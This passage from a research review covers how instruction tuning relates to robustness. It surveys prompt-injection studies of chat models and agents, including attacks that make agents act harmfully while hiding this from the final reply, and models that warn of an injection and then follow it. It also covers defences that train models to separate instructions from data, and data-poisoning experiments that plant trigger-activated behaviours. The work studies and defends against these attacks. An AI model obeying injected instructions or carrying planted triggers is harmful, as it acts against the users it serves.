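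Comparing released models also can't show whether instruction tuning helps a model recover, because the tuned versions have usually had preference training or reinforcement learning as well. Kamijo and colleagues do not determine which of these stages helps. Testing OLMo 2 after each stage would help separate their effects, but it would miss any effect of the FLAN data in its pretraining.

A better experiment would start from a base model with no deliberate instruction data in its pretraining and train three copies for the same number of tokens:

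| Copy | Training data | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many tasks with natural-language instructions | Nothing, as this is the method under test |
| B | The same tasks and answers, with a short tag in place of each instruction | Practice on the tasks |
| C | Ordinary pretraining text | Further training of any kind |

The data for A and B should not include the test tasks. All the copies and the original base model should get the same solved examples and choose only among allowed answers, so that formatting errors do not count as failures of robustness. The researchers would then test each model with the same random noise and use several attack methods to search separately for changes that damage each model's performance. People would check that the altered inputs still had the same right answers. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much the results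 vary by chance.

The main comparison would be how often each model fails on altered versions of questions that all the models originally answered correctly. If A fails less often than B, the instructions themselves have made the model more robust. If A and B both fail less often than C by about the same amount, the benefit comes from training on many tasks, and the instructions add little.

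## Instructions hidden in inputs and poisoned training examples

In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides a new task in the material a model is processing, whereas a typo or a synonym changes only how the existing task is written. For example, a web page that a user asks an assistant to summarise might contain a sentence asking for something else. The attack succeeds if the assistant does what that sentence asks. An attacker who can contribute to the training mixture can also try *data poisoning*, which means adding examples intended to plant an unwanted behaviour.

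### Why a model may follow the wrong instruction

Once a template is filled in, the model receives the instruction and the data as one sequence of tokens. The training loss doesn't mark which tokens came from the template and which came from the slot. Position doesn't distinguish them either, because some templates put the question before the passage and others put it after.

A model could still learn to distinguish the user's instruction from instructions inside a passage if training passages often contained instructions and the target outputs didn't follow them. But reviews and news articles seldom contain competing instructions, so following only the user's instruction fits the training data about as well as following anything that reads like an instruction.

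The markers that separate turns in a chat can also show whether text comes from the developer, the user or a tool such as a search engine. But they are tokens like any others, and they help only if the model has learned to treat text differently based on them.

*Silent Egress* (2026) argues that better instruction following can make a model more exposed, because a perfect instruction follower would do whatever an injected instruction asked. This is true if the model follows every instruction in its input, but a model that perfectly followed the user's instructions, when asked to summarise a document, would summarise an injected instruction instead of acting on it. Most instruction-following benchmarks contain no conflicting instructions, so a high score doesn't show whether a model has learned to follow any instruction or only the user's.

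Some comparisons seem to support the claim. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) reports tests from 2022 in which injections hijacked GPT-3 24.28% of the time and the much smaller GPT-2 7.85% of the time. Those models differ in size and pretraining, so the result is weak evidence about instruction tuning. In *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), both kinds of attack succeeded every time against GPT-3.5 Turbo, and roughly a tenth to a quarter as often against models tuned for a single task. Such models have little general ability to follow instructions for an attacker to exploit, but they also lack the main benefit of instruction tuning.

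### Comparing instruction following with robustness

Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) compared the two abilities directly in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*. They took 1,000 items from each of four question-answering datasets and gave each model a question with a passage containing the answer. They added a second, harmless question to the end of the passage, which also contained the answer to that question. In the prompt, they enclosed the passage in tags, told the model to ignore any instructions inside them, and included four solved examples.

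They used two measures, the performance drop rate (PDR) and the instruction discrimination rate (IDR):

$$\mathrm{PDR}=\frac{A-A'}{A},\qquad \mathrm{IDR}=\frac{A'}{A'+B'}$$

where

- $A$ is accuracy on the user's question with the original passage;
- $A'$ is accuracy on the user's question after the injection;
- $B'$ is accuracy after the injection when the scorer expects the answer to the injected question.

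If accuracy on the user's question falls from 80% to 20%, and 60% of replies correctly answer the injected question, the PDR is 75% and the IDR is 0.25. A robust model has a low PDR and a high IDR.

The table compares robustness with each model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests:

| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | Robustness to injection |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 92.66% | Among the three lowest |
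| Claude-2 | 91.36% | Among the three highest |
| Zephyr-7B | 90.60% | Lowest |
| Vicuna-33B | 88.99% | Among the three highest |
| Vicuna-13B | 82.11% | Middle |
| LLaMA2-13B-Chat | 81.09% | Middle |
| Alpaca-7B | 26.46% | Among the three lowest |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | not listed | Among the three highest |

Win rate did not predict robustness. The three models that won more than 90% of comparisons include one of the most robust models and two of the least robust, while Alpaca did badly on both tests. The less robust models were also very sensitive to the position of the injected question, which harmed performance most when it came at the end of the passage. Li and colleagues suggest that these models respond to the last part of a prompt without taking the rest into account.

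One result fits the original claim better. When the researchers added wording designed to override the user's question, the three most robust models lost much more accuracy, while the three least robust hardly changed. Understanding the whole prompt may make a model easier to mislead this way. But the least robust models had already lost much of their accuracy, so they had less to lose.

Human annotators checked 100 items and found a similar ranking. They also found that Claude-2 and Zephyr tended to answer both questions, which is a milder failure than ignoring the user. All eight models had some form of instruction tuning, so the study can't show whether tuning made them more vulnerable.

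### Models of 2025 and 2026

Many current models work as agents that send messages, edit files and run programs, so an injection can cause a harmful action as well as a wrong answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to cause a harmful action and keep it out of the model's final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Capability and robustness were only weakly correlated.

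These percentages don't estimate risk in ordinary use. Participants could see the conversation before writing an attack and try repeatedly, which real attackers often can't do. They also chose which models and scenarios to attack, so the models did not all face the same attempts.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 computing tasks with a fixed set of 56 attack scenarios, and 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. Models with higher MMLU-Pro scores were slightly less vulnerable, but the correlation was only −0.28, so capability accounts for about 8% of the variation in attack success. GPT-5 was more vulnerable (26.3%) than the smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%) and the newer GPT-5.4 (12.6%). GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as a necessary part of the job, and it still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs.

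Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but only because a spending limit cut its runs short. The software around the model also affects whether attacks succeed. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, only 22.4% worked again.

*When the Manual Lies* (2026), by contrast, found that more capable models were more likely to carry out attacks placed in tool descriptions. The five most capable models did so in over 89% of cases, while a weaker model, Qwen3 32B, sometimes avoided harm because it couldn't complete the steps. An agent has to follow tool descriptions to use the tools, so it has good reason to expect instructions there.

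The results are easier to reconcile if one separates two conditions for a successful attack:

$$s=a\times e$$

where

- $s$ is the probability that an attack succeeds;
- $a$ is the probability that the model treats the injected text as an instruction;
- $e$ is the probability that it can then carry the instruction out.

Attacks would succeed 16% of the time against a weak model with $a=0.8$ and $e=0.2$, and 18% of the time against a strong one with $a=0.2$ and $e=0.9$. Greater capability raises $e$, while $a$ depends on what the model has learned about whose instructions to follow.

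Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, give figures for two Qwen models, before adding any defence of their own, that fit this account:

| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent tasks completed (AgentDojo) | 43.3% | 89.7% |
| Attacks that succeeded, AgentDojo | 3.4% | 26.7% |
| Attacks that succeeded, InjecAgent | 3.3% | 22.9% |
| Attacks that succeeded, SEP | 97.3% | 98.9% |

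SEP requires only a written reply, which both models can produce, and both nearly always followed the injection. On AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which require tool use, the more capable model was much more vulnerable. The two models also come from different generations, so capability may not be the only cause.

Attack success rates can be low because a model is incompetent. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), which tested injections from real web pages, reports that many attacks failed because the model produced no usable output. Small models were still the most susceptible overall, at 4.2%, compared with 1.2% for large models and 0.6% for closed-source ones. Some models warned about an injection and then followed it.

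### Altered text and injected text

A model that copes well with altered text may still follow injected instructions. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, tested both on decision models, which take an instruction and return a choice or score instead of free text. The table gives results for six of them, counting only items each model originally got right. An item counts as a failure if any of several attacks on it worked:

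| Model | Wrong after altered text | Gave the attacker's answer after injected text |
|---|---|---|
| AutoTrust | 12.5% | 53.3% |
| OpenJEV | 12.8% | 62.4% |
| Liquid D1 | 19.5% | 12.1% |
| KEV | 20.0% | 15.4% |
| Bosun | 22.5% | 39.6% |
| Jev | 36.6% | 41.9% |

The two models that resisted altered text best were the most vulnerable to injection. Jev's score in the first column is high partly because the researchers searched for alterations that fooled Jev and then tried them on the other models. When 30 models were tested on a smaller, checked set of attacks, the model with the lowest failure rate on altered text (11.4%) gave the attacker's answer to 55.3% of injections.

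Typos and injections require different abilities from a model. It has to recover the original meaning of text that contains a typo, but it has to avoid acting on an injection whose meaning is already clear. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports a similar difference in models that rank search results or grade replies. Training against changed words did not protect these models well against inserted text, and combining several kinds of adversarial training worked better than any one of them.

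### Training models to separate instructions from data

One way to defend a model is to supply the examples that ordinary instruction data lacks. SecAlign, an earlier method that Chen and colleagues improve on, puts outside material in a separate, marked part of the prompt and inserts an unrelated instruction into it. Each training item has a good reply, which answers the user, and a bad one, which answers the inserted instruction. Training minimises

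$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[g(r^{+})-g(r^{-})]\big),\qquad g(r)=\log p_\theta(r\mid x)-\log p_0(r\mid x)$$

where

- $x$ is the prompt with the inserted instruction;
- $r^{+}$ is the good reply and $r^{-}$ the bad one;
- $p_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, and $p_0$ the probability under the same model before training;
- $g(r)$ is how much training has raised the log-probability of reply $r$;
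- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1;
- $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in the probabilities.

At the start, both values of $g$ are 0, so the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the good reply becomes more probable relative to the bad one. Unlike the ordinary instruction-tuning loss, this one depends directly on whose instruction the model follows.

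The original method had a serious side effect. It almost always placed the inserted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's, and often returned nothing. Meta-SecAlign places about half the insertions at the beginning. It also takes the good and bad replies from the model itself instead of an older one, so that training doesn't change its style unnecessarily. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B:

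| Test | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo, attacks that succeeded | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Web tasks completed (WASP) | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| SEP, attacks that succeeded | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| GPQA, science questions | 50.0% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| Attacks optimised against each model | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

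Only this model completed many more AgentDojo tasks after the training, while three others lost one or two points. The main weakness, shown in the last row, is that an attacker who can search for text that works against the defended model still succeeds almost half the time. The training did improve one ordinary ability, paraphrasing commands without carrying them out, which the defended model did successfully 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8%.

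Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to rank instructions by source: system first, then developer, user and tool. They define the acceptable replies step by step, starting from all possible replies:

$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if any reply is in both sets}\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $C_i$ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions from source $i$, and $B_i$ is the set of replies still acceptable after considering that source. If the developer requires French and the user requests a poem, the model should write a poem in French. If a search result then contains an instruction to reply in English, no reply can satisfy all three instructions, so the model ignores that instruction.

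Taken literally, this rule excludes only instructions that conflict with those from a higher-priority source. An injected request that only adds a task would still count as a valid instruction unless a higher-priority source forbids it. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5 often failed by following such requests.

The training used reinforcement learning on simple tasks that a program could grade, while another model kept searching for instructions that broke the ranking. Some tasks penalised needless refusals. Robustness rose from an average of 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests, and from 63.8% to 88.2% against people who adapted their attacks. Scores on science and mathematics hardly changed, but the model's win rate in chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

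Supervised tuning with ordinary next-token training can also teach the distinction if the examples show what to ignore. In *Know Thy Enemy*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to list every instruction in the prompt, judge whether each conflicts with the system's rules, and then reply. The tuned models resisted 90.9% to 98.0% of attacks on average, depending on the type of harm, with no reported loss of usefulness.

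### Poisoned examples in the training mixture

Developers of large instruction collections often accept data from many contributors, and a small amount of bad data can change a model's behaviour. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023) altered between 1% and 10% of 52,000 training examples so that the answers mentioned a brand or refused harmless requests. The tuned models showed the same behaviour on a separate set of instructions written by people. Their text remained about as fluent as before, so an ordinary quality check could miss the change. Larger models picked up the brand mentions more readily.

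Even without an attacker, harmless further tuning can erode a model's earlier safety training. Guo and colleagues note that training models to follow instructions can make them more willing to comply with malicious requests.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, tested whether poisoned training examples affect tasks absent from training. They tuned T5 models on ten classification datasets with about 500 examples each, and added examples that linked a chosen phrase with positive labels. With 100 mislabelled examples, about 2% of the data, a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts containing the phrase, averaged over 13 held-out tasks. When the added examples were correctly labelled, it misclassified 55.6%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall.

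A second experiment, on the 756 training tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, tested whether poisoned examples could make the model fail at any task when the phrase appeared. With the number of poisoned examples fixed, spreading them over two tasks barely affected scores on held-out tasks, while spreading them over 36 lowered those scores by more than 40 points. Task variety, which helps a model generalise to new tasks, also helped the unwanted behaviour generalise.

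Larger models were more vulnerable in the first experiment, but in the second, the 11-billion-parameter model lost fewer points (25.0) than the 770-million-parameter model (36.9).

Defences against poisoning reduce accuracy somewhat. Wan and colleagues removed the 6.3% of training examples with the highest loss, which included half the poisoned ones. Misclassification fell to 35.2%, and ordinary accuracy fell by 3 points. Stopping training early reduced misclassification to 21.4% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5 points.

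### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean examples to poisoned training data can strengthen the poison's effect. In one experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing a particular name. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the original model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists from prompts without that name, the trained copy answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared, and never otherwise.

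Longer training was not the cause, because the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned and vanished when all or none of it was. Other kinds of data gave similar results:

| Planted behaviour | Poisoned data only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Writing as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
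| Misaligned replies, under the training prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreading marked images of digits | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The second row is the most worrying for safety, although the rate for the untrained model was already 4.3%.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger (here, the name) always occur together, so training can't separate their effects and mostly links the behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task show that the task alone does not produce the behaviour, which leaves the trigger. The predicted share of the behaviour that appears is

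$$S=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

where

- $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples;
- $q$ is how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1;
- $a$ and $c$ are constants for how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, with $c$ much larger.

With the researchers' illustrative values, $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, the formula predicts 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples with no clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. It does not explain why very large amounts of poisoned data worked on one of the models without any clean data.

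The type of clean data matters. General instructions had no effect when used in place of the ordinary number lists, but mixtures of half lists and half general instructions still produced some German. An instruction-tuning mixture often contains many clean examples of each task in the same format, which could supply the necessary contrast. Wan and colleagues always trained on poisoned and clean examples together, so their results can't show whether the clean examples helped.

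The language-model experiments used only two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and nearly all used LoRA instead of training the whole model. Nobody has shown the effect in a full-scale instruction mixture. The effect still means that developers can't establish that a dataset is safe by training a model on that dataset alone, because the same examples may introduce an unwanted behaviour when combined with the rest of the mixture.
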